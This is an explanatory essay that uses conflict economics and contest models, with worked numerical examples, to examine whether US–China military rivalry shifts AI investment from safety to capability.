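# How military rivalry crowds out investment in AI safety

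## The claim and the assumptions behind it

Governments and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) divide their money, staff and computing power between capability and safety. Capability investment makes AI more powerful or brings it into use sooner, including military use. Safety investment lowers the chance that AI causes a disaster. It includes research on controlling AI systems, testing before release, and any speed or performance that a developer gives up to be cautious. A familiar argument in AI policy holds that rivalry, above all military rivalry between the United States and China, shifts investment from safety to capability. One way to examine this argument is through conflict economics, which studies rivals who must choose between producing things and arming to win or keep them.

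At its simplest, the claim is that an external threat crowds out investment in safety. Suppose a government laboratory has 1,000 advanced chips and 100 researchers, and assigns 200 chips and 20 researchers to safety. Its director learns that a rival state thought to be two years behind is only six months behind. The laboratory gets no more chips, so the director moves 100 chips and ten researchers from safety to the next, more powerful model. Safety investment has halved, although the new model is no less dangerous than before and may well need more testing.

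### The terms

An external threat here is anything outside a state or lab that raises the return to relative capability, meaning the gain from one more unit spent on getting or staying ahead. Examples include a stronger rival, a larger prize for winning, and a rival whose victory would hurt more. The threat works through opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Ten researchers who study safety are not building the next model, and that loss is greater when the rival is six months away.

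Crowding out is a fall in safety investment caused by a rise in capability or defence spending. The fall can be in the amount invested in safety or in safety's share of the total. With a fixed budget, as in the example, both fall together. But threats also increase budgets. If the government doubles the laboratory's stock to 2,000 chips and the director gives 300 of them to safety, the amount rises from 200 to 300 while the share drops from 20% to 15%. Observers can then correctly report opposite effects of rivalry on safety spending by using different figures. The better measure depends on the hazard. If more powerful systems need more safety work, a falling share is a warning even when the amount rises. If safety is a problem that only has to be solved once, the amount is the better measure.

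The remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A side's best response is the option that serves it best given what the other side does. In a Nash equilibrium, every side is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would end up alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily the best outcome for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game that writers on AI races invoke most often, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that both were careful.

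To explain why self-interest would produce too little safety, economists would look first for an externality, an effect of a choice on people who had no say in it and aren't compensated for it. A related idea is the public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Published research on how to control AI systems is a fair example, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

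### How military rivalry reaches the labs

Rivalry between states is easily confused with rivalry between labs, because both can lead to hurried work. States compete for security and influence with no court above them, while labs compete for customers, investors and staff under laws that a government can enforce. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading American lab, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Those incentives would exist even if China had no AI industry. A lab's decision to cut testing to beat a competitor's product launch is therefore evidence of military crowding out only if the threat between states contributed to it.

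Contracts are the most visible route. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), and by May 2026 eight companies had agreed to put their models on its classified networks. The terms may matter more than the money. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, asked in its January 2026 AI strategy for the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in future purchases. That leaves about a month for any testing specific to military use. The department also called for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

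Governments can also apply pressure. After Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then made such pressure general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from its principles, subject to waivers of up to a year. The dispute shows that a government can make caution cost a lab money, but it does not show safety research losing money, because it concerned how the military may use a model.

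Rivalry can also lead to relaxed rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians and industry leaders cite the race with China to argue against regulation at home. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would forfeit the edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Two weeks later, the White House hosted the heads of the big technology companies, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The absence of a rule removes a minimum for safety spending without reallocating any chips, and competition then determines whether the spending falls.

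The effect of subsidies on safety investment is harder to predict. NSPM-11 offers willing companies threat intelligence, joint security research and better protection for their data centres. This help is in kind and is meant to stop theft of American models, but a lab that no longer has to pay for all of its own security can spend the savings on either safety or capability.

### Four premises

The argument from military rivalry to neglected safety rests on four premises:

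1. What matters to each side is its capability relative to its rival's.
2. Safety and capability draw on the same resources.
3. Part of the harm from neglected safety falls on others.
4. A threat raises the return to capability more than it raises the return to safety.

Because relative capability matters, each side has a reason to react to the other. Under premise 4, it reacts by putting more into capability, which leaves less for safety because both draw on the same resources. Because the harm from cutting safety also falls on others, a state under threat cuts more than would be good for everybody together. If the state bore all the risk itself, the cut might simply be a sensible trade.

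Many people in power talk as if premise 1 were true. Anthropic argued in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". The News International reported in *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) that President Trump, asked whether he would support slowing AI down over safety fears, refused, citing China, and added "Whoever wins AI wins". A state that held back a dangerous system while a rival was close behind, because it feared the system more than coming second, would be evidence against the premise. Roussel and colleagues show that such restraint can be rational. In their model, two states each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, and the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) can exceed the value of winning. When the loss is large enough, pausing becomes each state's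 best response. This is a theorem about a model, and it shows only that the value of beating a rival need not outweigh the harm from a catastrophe.

The usual term for premise 2 is "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for the progress a developer loses by testing for safety. Some models assume the common pool from the start. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more competitors shifts a fixed stock of resources toward speed. The premise would fail if safety work also made systems more useful, or if safety specialists could not have done capability work anyway.

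American policy offers evidence for and against this claim. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Nguyen sees speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Horowitz is warier and points to the gap between the memorandum's wording and what people believe about its implementation. There is reason to be wary, because the memorandum attaches no sum to the research, and five months earlier the Department of War had listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can now waive any requirement not set by statute.

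The harm to others in premise 3 is clearest when one side's choices impose a risk of disaster on every side. Loss of control over a superintelligence, for example, would threaten the developer and its rival alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the point further. If a system carries a 10% risk of disaster whoever builds it, and somebody will certainly build it, then a state faces the same 10% whether it comes first or second. Its decision whether to hurry then depends only on the value of being first. This reasoning requires both assumptions, and it weakens if a careful builder would run a smaller risk than a careless one.

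Some safety failures harm the party that neglected safety, as when a targeting system fires on its own side's troops or a model leaks its owner's secrets. Self-interest may be enough to prevent these failures. A liability law that charged developers for all the damage their systems cause might also give them enough reason to invest in safety. Evidence that the worst harms fall mainly on whoever neglected safety would count against premise 3.

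The argument depends most on premise 4, and official language has been bluntest about it. In its strategy, the Department of War tells its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which might mean agreement among offices rather than the behaviour of AI models, but speed comes first on either reading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival. Neither source measures actual spending, since one states priorities and the other makes a forecast.

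A threat can also raise the return on safety spending, for instance when enemy hackers make a weakly protected model a liability, or when a commander needs a weapon that works the first time. Premise 4 would be in doubt if safety's share of budgets held steady or rose after a threat grew, with nothing else to explain it. The current debate over slowing down is a weak test of the premise, because the participants mostly accept it and disagree about the size of the threat. Amodei wants to slow the pace of AI, but only to the extent that China will not catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause as soon as possible and seek a deal with China, but if the talks failed he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that the United States has room to slow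 down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. All three treat the US lead over China as a limit on how cautious the United States can be.

### The argument as a formula

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the argument in one line. Most of their paper concerns an economy in which AI agents do the work and human checking is the scarce resource, but they also treat the arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state *i* facing a rival *j* maximises its security:

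*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ

Here *m* is a state's AI capability, and the "rivalry coefficient" ψ (psi) is how much security a state loses for each unit of capability its rival has, with ψ > 0. Catalini and colleagues also assume premise 2, that more alignment, written τ (tau), slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses for safety falls behind its rival. Both states therefore reduce alignment to the lowest workable level, and the equilibrium level is below the one that would be best for the world: τ(Nash) < τ(Global). Catalini and colleagues apply the same inequality to competing labs.

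In this numerical example, a state that races reaches a capability of 10 and a careful one reaches 8. The first two columns of results use the formula as it stands. The last column adds a shared hazard, which the formula lacks. Each state that races causes 1.5 points of expected harm to itself and 1.5 to its rival.

| What the two states do | Security if ψ = 0.5 | Security if ψ = 1.5 | Security if ψ = 0.5, with shared hazard |
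|---|---|---|---|
| It races, rival is careful | 6 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Both are careful | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Both race | 5 | −5 | 2 |
| It is careful, rival races | 3 | −7 | 1.5 |

Racing is the best response in every column. When ψ is 0.5, though, there is no dilemma, because both states race and end with 5 each, more than the 4 each would get from joint caution. Under the formula alone, racing leaves both worse off than joint caution only when ψ exceeds 1, meaning that a unit of the rival's capability hurts a state more than a unit of its own helps. The shared hazard restores the dilemma even when ψ is 0.5, because a racing state gains 2 points of capability and bears only half of the 3 points of harm it causes. If it bore all 3, it would choose caution. Premise 3 can therefore produce the dilemma that Catalini and colleagues attribute to rivalry.

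A more serious difficulty is that the gain from racing doesn't depend on the rivalry. It is 2 points in both columns without the hazard and half a point in the column with it, and it would be the same if ψ were zero. The formula subtracts the rival's capability, which the state cannot change by its own choice, so a unit of the state's own capability adds one unit of security however fierce the rivalry. A state with no rival would neglect alignment just as much, since nothing in the formula rewards safety. The formula therefore assumes neglect of safety and leaves out premise 4. To capture the director who moves ten researchers on hearing that a rival is closer, a model has to let the rival's strength change how much security an extra unit of capability adds. Models built on a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into its probability of winning, can do this.

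## How contest models turn insecurity into arms spending

A contest is a game in which each side spends resources to raise its own chance of winning a prize, which lowers the others' chances. Armies compete this way, as do litigants who hire better lawyers and companies that lobby for the same monopoly. Each side's gain from one more unit of effort depends on how much effort its rival makes, a dependence missing from Catalini and colleagues' formula.

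Economists took a long time to apply the idea to arms. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) credit the first model to Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 described an economy where people choose between producing goods and seizing what others have produced. Hardly anyone took up this model, although Haavelmo's work in statistics was influential. Gordon Tullock came to the subject by studying lobbying. In 1967 he compared interest groups that seek tariffs and monopolies to thieves, and in 1980 he supplied the formula that most later models use. Jack Hirshleifer applied the theory to war in a 1988 model where making guns reduces useful output. Hirshleifer (1989) then compared Tullock's formula with a rival one in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. Stergios Skaperdas extended the theory to more general kinds of production in 1992, and in 1996 he worked out which basic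 assumptions lead to each formula.

### From effort to the chance of winning

Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ stand for what two rivals spend on arms ("guns"). In Tullock's version of the contest success function, the ratio form, side 1 wins with probability

*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m*, which stood for capability in the formula of Catalini and colleagues, now stands for decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in arms raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67% if *m* is 1 and 89% if *m* is 3. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, interpret a low *m* as noise. When *m* is near zero, the contest is a lottery whatever the sides spend, and when *m* is very large, the better-armed side always wins.

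The main alternative, the logistic form, depends on the difference between the two efforts:

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁)])

Here exp is the exponential function and *k* plays the same role as *m*. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) illustrates the difference between the two forms with an example about soldiers. Under the ratio form, two soldiers have the same chance of beating one as 2,000 have of beating 1,000. Under the logistic form, two soldiers have the same chance of beating one as 1,001 have of beating 1,000, because the margin is one soldier in both cases.

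The two forms differ most in how they treat a side that spends nothing. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything to a rival who spends anything, so peace without arms is never an equilibrium. The logistic form leaves an unarmed side some chance of success. Hirshleifer gives an example with a prize of 100 and *k* = 0.04, in which neither side gains by arming and each expects 50. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, each side would spend 25 on the same prize and expect only 25. The logistic form also allows one-sided submission. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and has a 93% chance of winning, while the second spends nothing and has a 7% chance.

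Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suited open battlefields and well-informed armies, while the logistic form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. The choice also matters for AI, because only the logistic form leaves something to a state that stays out of the race. But most models of conflict use the ratio form, largely because the logistic form often has no equilibrium in which both sides settle on a definite level of arms.

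### Arming for a fixed prize

Take two identical sides that are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average outcome and not about the gamble. They contest a resource worth 2*R*, or *R* per side, and no court can divide it for them. Side 1's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends on arms whether it wins or loses:

*V*₁ = *p*₁ × 2*R* − *G*₁

It pays to go on arming until the last unit of arms adds exactly one unit to expected winnings. Differentiating the ratio form shows that an extra unit of arms raises the chance of winning by *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *G*₁, where *p*₂ is the rival's chance. At the best choice, therefore,

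(*m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *G*₁) × 2*R* = 1

Because the sides are identical, they arm equally and each wins half the time. Putting ½ for both probabilities reduces the condition to *mR* / 2*G* = 1, so that each side spends

*G* = *mR* / 2

and expects to end with *R* − *mR*/2. With *R* = 100 and *m* = 1, each side spends 50 and keeps 50. Without arms, they could have split the resource and had 100 each. The spending is pure waste, since it leaves the odds exactly where they were, yet neither side can safely give it up. If both disarmed, a side that then bought a single unit of arms would take all 200.

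The condition also shows how a rival's strength affects the return to arms. For a given level of one's own arms, the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ is largest when the two sides are evenly matched. In the example with *m* = 1, a side's best response is to spend 32 if its rival spends 8, 48 if the rival spends 32, and 50 if the rival spends 50. If the rival spends 128, the best response falls back to 32 because catching up has become too expensive. This explains how premise 4 works and where it stops applying. A rival that closes the gap raises the return to capability, as in the case of the laboratory director, but one that has already pulled far ahead lowers it.

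### Guns versus butter

Nobody produces anything in the fixed-prize model. In the guns-versus-butter model, each side starts with resources *R*, turns *G* of them into arms and the rest into useful goods ("butter"), and the winner takes all the butter that both sides have made. Side 1's expected payoff becomes

*V*₁ = *p*₁ × (2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂)

An extra gun still raises the chance of winning, but it now costs a unit of butter, which the side would have enjoyed only if it had won. The best choice balances the two:

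(*m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *G*₁) × (2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = *p*₁

For identical sides, both probabilities are again ½ and the condition simplifies to *m*(*R* − *G*) = *G*. Each side therefore spends

*G* = *mR* / (*m* + 1)

and expects to consume half of the remaining butter, which comes to *R*/(*m* + 1). The table works out both models for *R* = 100.

| Model | Decisiveness (*m*) | Each side spends on arms | Each side ends with |
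|---|---|---|---|
| No arms | any | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed prize | 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Fixed prize | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Guns versus butter | 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Guns versus butter | 1 | 50 | 50 |

At *m* = 0.5, the sides arm more heavily when they also produce. Each side loses less by arming, because half of the butter it gives up would have gone to the rival anyway. But the prize shrinks as both sides arm, which weakens the incentive to arm, and at *m* = 1 the two effects cancel out.

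The share of resources that goes to arms is *m*/(*m* + 1), which doesn't depend on *R*. If both sides become twice as rich, they buy twice as many arms and make twice as much butter. Greater decisiveness does crowd out butter. When *m* rises from 0.5 to 1, arms go from a third of the budget to half, and butter falls both as a share and in amount. Safety would be another use of the budget, but this version of the model doesn't include it.

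### The paradox of power

Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, with *m* = 1. In this model, both spend 50 on arms, which is *m*/(*m* + 1) times their average resources. Both sides are fighting over the same pool of butter with the same contest success function, so a side's own wealth doesn't affect how much it gains from another gun. The poorer side puts 83% of its resources into arms and the richer side 36%. The richer side then makes 90 of the 100 units of butter, and each side expects to consume 50. Hirshleifer named this tendency the paradox of power and attributed it to the poorer side gaining relatively more from seizing goods than from making them.

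Under the same formula, if a rival's resources grow from 100 to 150 while the state's own budget stays at 100, each side's arms spending rises from 50 to 62.5. The state's own output of butter falls from 50 to 37.5, so the external threat crowds out butter both in amount and as a share of the state's budget. Oddly, the state still ends up better off, expecting to consume 62.5 instead of 50, because a richer rival has more to seize. Few governments see a rival's growth that way, which suggests that the model leaves out much of what they fear.

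The paradox fails when the gap in resources is too wide. A side with 40 units that faces a side with 160 would like to spend 50 on arms, so it spends all 40. The richer side then expects about 61 units of butter and the poorer side about 49. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list other exceptions. If the two sides' contributions to production complement each other, or if the sides dislike risk, the richer side may arm more and be more likely to win.

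Unlike a wealthier side, a side that is better at making butter buys fewer guns, because it gives up more butter for each one. With *m* = 1, if one side is four times as productive as its rival, the rival buys twice as many guns and wins two times out of three. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this pattern in much of human history, when kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them.

Trade between rivals raises a similar problem. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) describes a model from *Prudence versus Predation* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) in which two countries can trade now and may fight later. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade, and it arms more than its size would suggest. If the difference in size is large enough, the larger country therefore does best to stop trading with the smaller one altogether. Skaperdas and Vaidya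 think the model helps explain American sanctions against Japan before the Second World War.

### Attack and defence

So far, equally armed sides have had equal chances of winning, but a defender behind a mountain range may have better odds. In 1995 Grossman and Kim distinguished attack from defence by giving the two sides' arms different weights, φ (phi) and 1 − φ. When both sides spend the same on arms, the side with weight φ wins with probability φ.

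In the fixed-prize model, each side then spends 2*mR*φ(1 − φ). If *R* = 100, *m* = 1 and the defender's weight is 0.8, each side spends 32, compared with 50 in an even contest. The defender expects to end with 128 and the attacker with 8. An advantage for defence saves both sides money, and an equally large advantage for attack would save them just as much, because spending in this formula depends on how lopsided the contest is, not on which side is favoured. The formula therefore cannot represent the fear that a new weapon will make attack easier for everyone.

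### Arming without war, and fighting to stop arming

These results hold even if nobody fights. In another version of the guns-versus-butter model, the two sides arm, then bargain, and go to war only if the talks fail. Let *R* = 100 and *m* = 1, and suppose that war would destroy half of the butter. Both sides prefer a deal, but its terms depend on their arms. If they divide the butter according to their chances of winning a war, each spends 50 on arms, the same as if it expected to fight. If they split the gain from avoiding war equally, guns matter less to the outcome. Each side then spends 33 and keeps 67, compared with the 25 it could expect from war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats can reduce arming even without a higher authority to enforce them.

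A common objection to such models is that the sides play only once, while real rivals meet year after year. A long line of work going back to Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) suggests that repetition helps, because a side that cares about the future has more to lose if cooperation collapses. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reached the opposite conclusion in 2000 for rivals that can't make binding long-term agreements on arms, because settling today means having to arm again tomorrow, while a war may remove the rival for good.

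In their two-period example, two sides contest 200 units in each period, *m* is 1, and both sides value the future as much as the present. A war in the first period eliminates the loser and destroys part of the resource in both periods. If war destroys 10%, each side expects 180 from fighting and 155 from settling, before subtracting the first period's arms, which are the same either way. The two options are equal if war destroys 20%, and at 30% settling is better, by 165 to 140. Patience makes war more attractive in this example, since sides that valued the future only half as much would fight only if war destroyed less than about 14%.

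This assumes that the loser never recovers and that no third party takes its place. President Trump made much the same assumption when he said that whoever wins AI wins. If a lead in AI were temporary, the case for making large sacrifices now to end the competition would be much weaker.

### How well the models fit real conflicts

Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat each side as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with a single budget. In real states, ministries compete for money, and private labs own most of the chips that a government might want for an AI race. People who must share a prize with the rest of their group have less reason to contribute to winning it, so models with unitary actors may overstate arming. The basic models also leave out generals and arms manufacturers who benefit from military spending, which could make the models understate arming instead.

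In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, although economists routinely estimate production functions. Two years later Hwang published estimates from 315 battles of the seventeenth century, where he measured effort by the number of soldiers, and 188 battles of the Second World War, where he used relative combat power. He estimated decisiveness at about 0.70 in the earlier battles and 3.42 in the later ones. At those values, other things being equal, a side with twice its enemy's strength would have won 62% of the time in the seventeenth century and 91% of the time in the Second World War. The ratio form fitted the earlier battles slightly better than the logistic form, predicting 67.6% of outcomes correctly against 65.4%. Hwang calls that conclusion tentative, and he couldn't repeat the comparison for the later battles because the data contain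 only ratios.

The fixed-prize formula stops working at the higher estimate. With *m* = 3.42 and *R* = 100, each side would spend 171 for expected winnings of 100, so a side would do better to stay out. The guns-versus-butter formula still works at that estimate and puts arms at 77% of resources, compared with 41% at the seventeenth-century estimate.

Both estimates warrant caution. Jia and Skaperdas point out that much of the evidence comes from military historians who knew who had won when they rated each army's morale and leadership. Effort and outcome also affect each other, since a commander who sees a battle going badly may stop sending troops. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets *m*. Military strength also depends on more than numbers. In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that numerical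 superiority remained crucial throughout. But in their estimates, as Jia and Skaperdas report them, better leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, while a one-point increase in the ratio of forces raised it by about five.

*Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) provides stronger evidence that money helps countries win. It covers more than 700 disputes between states from 1977 to 2013, only 1.4% of which were wars. Countries that spend heavily on arms may differ from their rivals in other ways, so the study uses changes in world commodity prices, which can enrich one side for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A windfall worth 10% of a country's GDP raised its chance of winning, rather than ending in a draw, by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of such windfalls went to the military, so if money helps only through military spending,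 an extra 10% of GDP spent on the military would raise the chance of winning by about 32 points. This supports the central assumption of contest models, that spending improves the odds, but it doesn't show which formula is right.

Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that conflict costs far more than the distortions economists usually study. They cite estimates that taxes cause inefficiency worth 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP, and trade barriers at most 0.2%. World military spending alone was about 2.3% of world GDP in 2023. One study they cite estimated the welfare cost of conflict at 8% of consumption on average across a large sample of countries, and around half in many poor ones. *The Price of War*, by Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), found that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of almost 10% in the country where it takes place. But the contrast is weaker for a rich country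 at peace than Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest, because military spending of 2.3% of GDP is within the range of the tax estimates.

That figure is also far below what the guns-versus-butter model predicts. If all output were at stake, arms spending of 2.3% would imply a decisiveness of only about 0.02, a small fraction of either of Hwang's estimates. More likely, rivals can seize only a small part of what other countries produce. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow for this in a model where part of the land is secure and arming is proportional to the insecure part. In the Second World War, when much more was at stake, the leading economies put up to 70% of national income into the war effort. The formulas are better at predicting whether arms spending will rise or fall than how large it will be.

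## Safety as a competing use of the same budget

Safety can take the place of butter in the guns-versus-butter model. Unlike butter, which a rival can seize, safety matters to both sides because one side's neglect of it may ruin them both. Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger added safety to this family of models more than a decade ago, in work on accidents and business risk rather than AI.

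### Hausken's models

Hausken compared fixed-prize and guns-versus-butter models in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (2005) and added safety in *Production, safety, fighting, and risk* (2011). In the 2011 model, two agents produce, invest in safety and fight over their joint output. If one agent has a higher unit cost of production, less emphasis on safety leads it to fight more, produce less and put less effort into safety, and it ends up better off. This result concerns unequal agents with everything else held constant, so it doesn't show that fighting always displaces safety.

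*Production versus safety in a risky competitive industry* (Hausken, 2012) models ordinary competition instead of fighting. Two firms first divide a resource between safety and production, then set prices for similar but not identical products. If risk reduction is concave, which usually means that each extra unit of safety removes less risk than the one before, a firm invests more in safety when its competitor does. If risk reduction is convex, so that returns increase, a firm invests less in safety when its competitor invests more.

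In equilibrium, both firms invest less in safety than a social planner would choose. Competition also leads them to invest less than they would if they maximised their joint profits.

One party's safety efforts can also replace another's. *The impact of disaster on the strategic interaction between company and government* models a company that divides its resource between safety and production, and a government that taxes production and makes its own safety efforts. The efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning each party does less when the other does more. A higher tax leads the company to invest more in safety and the government less. As the size of the possible disaster increases, both efforts grow up to a point and then shrink. However, a company and its government don't compete for a prize, so neither gains by being less careful than the other.

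### A worked example

None of these models includes a side that fears its rival's victory, but the following illustrative example does. Its survival formula is a simplification, not an estimate.

Two equal states each have a budget of 1. Each puts a share *g* into capability and the remaining 1 − *g* into safety. The chance that both survive is the average of their safety shares:

*S* = 1 − (*g*₁ + *g*₂) / 2

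A disaster leaves both states with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the ratio form of the contest success function gives each state's chance of winning. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, or how much worse off a state is when its rival wins safely than when it wins itself. At η = 0 a state doesn't mind losing, and at η = 1 a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a disaster.

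State 1 loses with probability *p*₂, and losing costs it η, so its expected payoff is

*V*₁ = *S* × (1 − η*p*₂)

Moving a unit of budget from safety to capability raises the state's chance of winning by *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *g*₁, as it did with arms. A better chance of winning is worth η for each unit of probability, provided that there is no disaster. The move also lowers the chance of survival by half a unit, because each state contributes half of the average. At the best choice, the gain equals the loss:

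*S* × η × (*m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ / *g*₁) = ½ × (1 − η*p*₂)

Identical states choose the same *g* and each wins half the time. The condition becomes η*m*(1 − *g*) = *g*(2 − η), which gives

*g* = η*m* / (η*m* + 2 − η)

The table shows the results for *m* = 1. Survival is the chance of no disaster, and the last column shows what each state could expect if both put everything into safety and had equal chances of winning.

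| Enmity (η) | Capability share | Survival | Each state's expected payoff | Payoff with full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At η = 1, the formula reduces to *m*/(*m* + 1), the share of resources that goes to arms in the guns-versus-butter model. The two models coincide because a state that gets nothing from surviving a defeat benefits from safety only if it wins, as it does from butter.

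In this formula, neglect of safety depends on rivalry, unlike in the formula of Catalini and colleagues. With no enmity, neither state spends anything on capability. As enmity (η) grows, winning matters more and survival is worth less, since a state that expects to lose half the time has less to protect. The average value of surviving falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as η rises from 0.2 to 1.

In the example, a state can also respond to either a rise or a fall in its rival's safety share by raising its own. When η and *m* are both 1, each state starts with a safety share of 50%. If the rival raises its share to 90%, the state's best response is to raise its own to about 65%. If the rival spends nothing on safety, the best response is about 59%, because survival then depends entirely on the state's own safety spending.

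### The contest and the externality

States in the example neglect safety because they want to win and because part of the harm falls on their rival. To separate the two causes, suppose that each state's disaster harmed only itself, while the contest stayed the same. A unit taken from safety would then lower the state's own chance of survival by a full unit instead of half, and the capability share would be

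*g* = η*m* / (η*m* + 4 − 2η)

With η and *m* at 1, the share of the budget spent on capability is one third instead of one half. A state that still shared the hazard, but had to pay for its rival's losses in a disaster, would choose the same share. So even a perfect liability law would leave a third of the budget in capability, because the state would still want to win.

If the two states chose together, they would put everything into safety, because equal amounts of capability would add risk without changing either state's odds of winning. This extreme result depends on assuming that capability is useful only for winning. States that also wanted AI for medicine or economic growth would accept some risk even if they had no rival.

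How much of the neglect each cause explains depends on which is removed first. In the example, removing the externality first lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 33%, so the externality accounts for 17 points and the contest for the other 33. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 50% to zero, so the contest accounts for all 50 points. The externality does no damage by itself here, because a state with nothing to win has no reason to impose risks on anyone.

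*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the same separation to three AI labs. The labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety. The model fixes the safety share, so the labs choose only how fast to develop AI. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding every lab to the same share of computing power for research would stretch this to 69 months. Unlike the states in the worked example, coordinated labs still develop AI because they value reaching the goal.

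At the model's racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the externality together can explain why a lab would reject a reduction of up to 0.0075, so the contest has to explain the rest. That conclusion follows partly from the calibration, which sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes labs race at the assumed speed. If overconfidence or investor pressure also makes labs hurry, the calculation counts it as part of the contest.

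The order in which the contest and the externality are removed matters in this model too. If development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case. The order matters because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard, which triples the weight of any private gain from speed, including the gain from winning. These percentages depend on a scenario with assumed risks, but in both cases the externality accounts for a substantial share of the gap, especially when the danger is lower.

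The externality can also keep firms in a race that they expect to harm them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, if there are enough competitors, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so a firm that left would lose its chance of winning but still face most of the danger.

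### When the share falls and the amount rises

Threats can also enlarge the budget, which the worked example holds fixed. If enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the budget grows by 30%, from 100 units to 130, then with *m* = 1 safety's share falls from 90% to 75%, but safety spending rises from 90 units to 97.5. For the same rise in enmity, any budget increase of more than 20% would raise safety spending.

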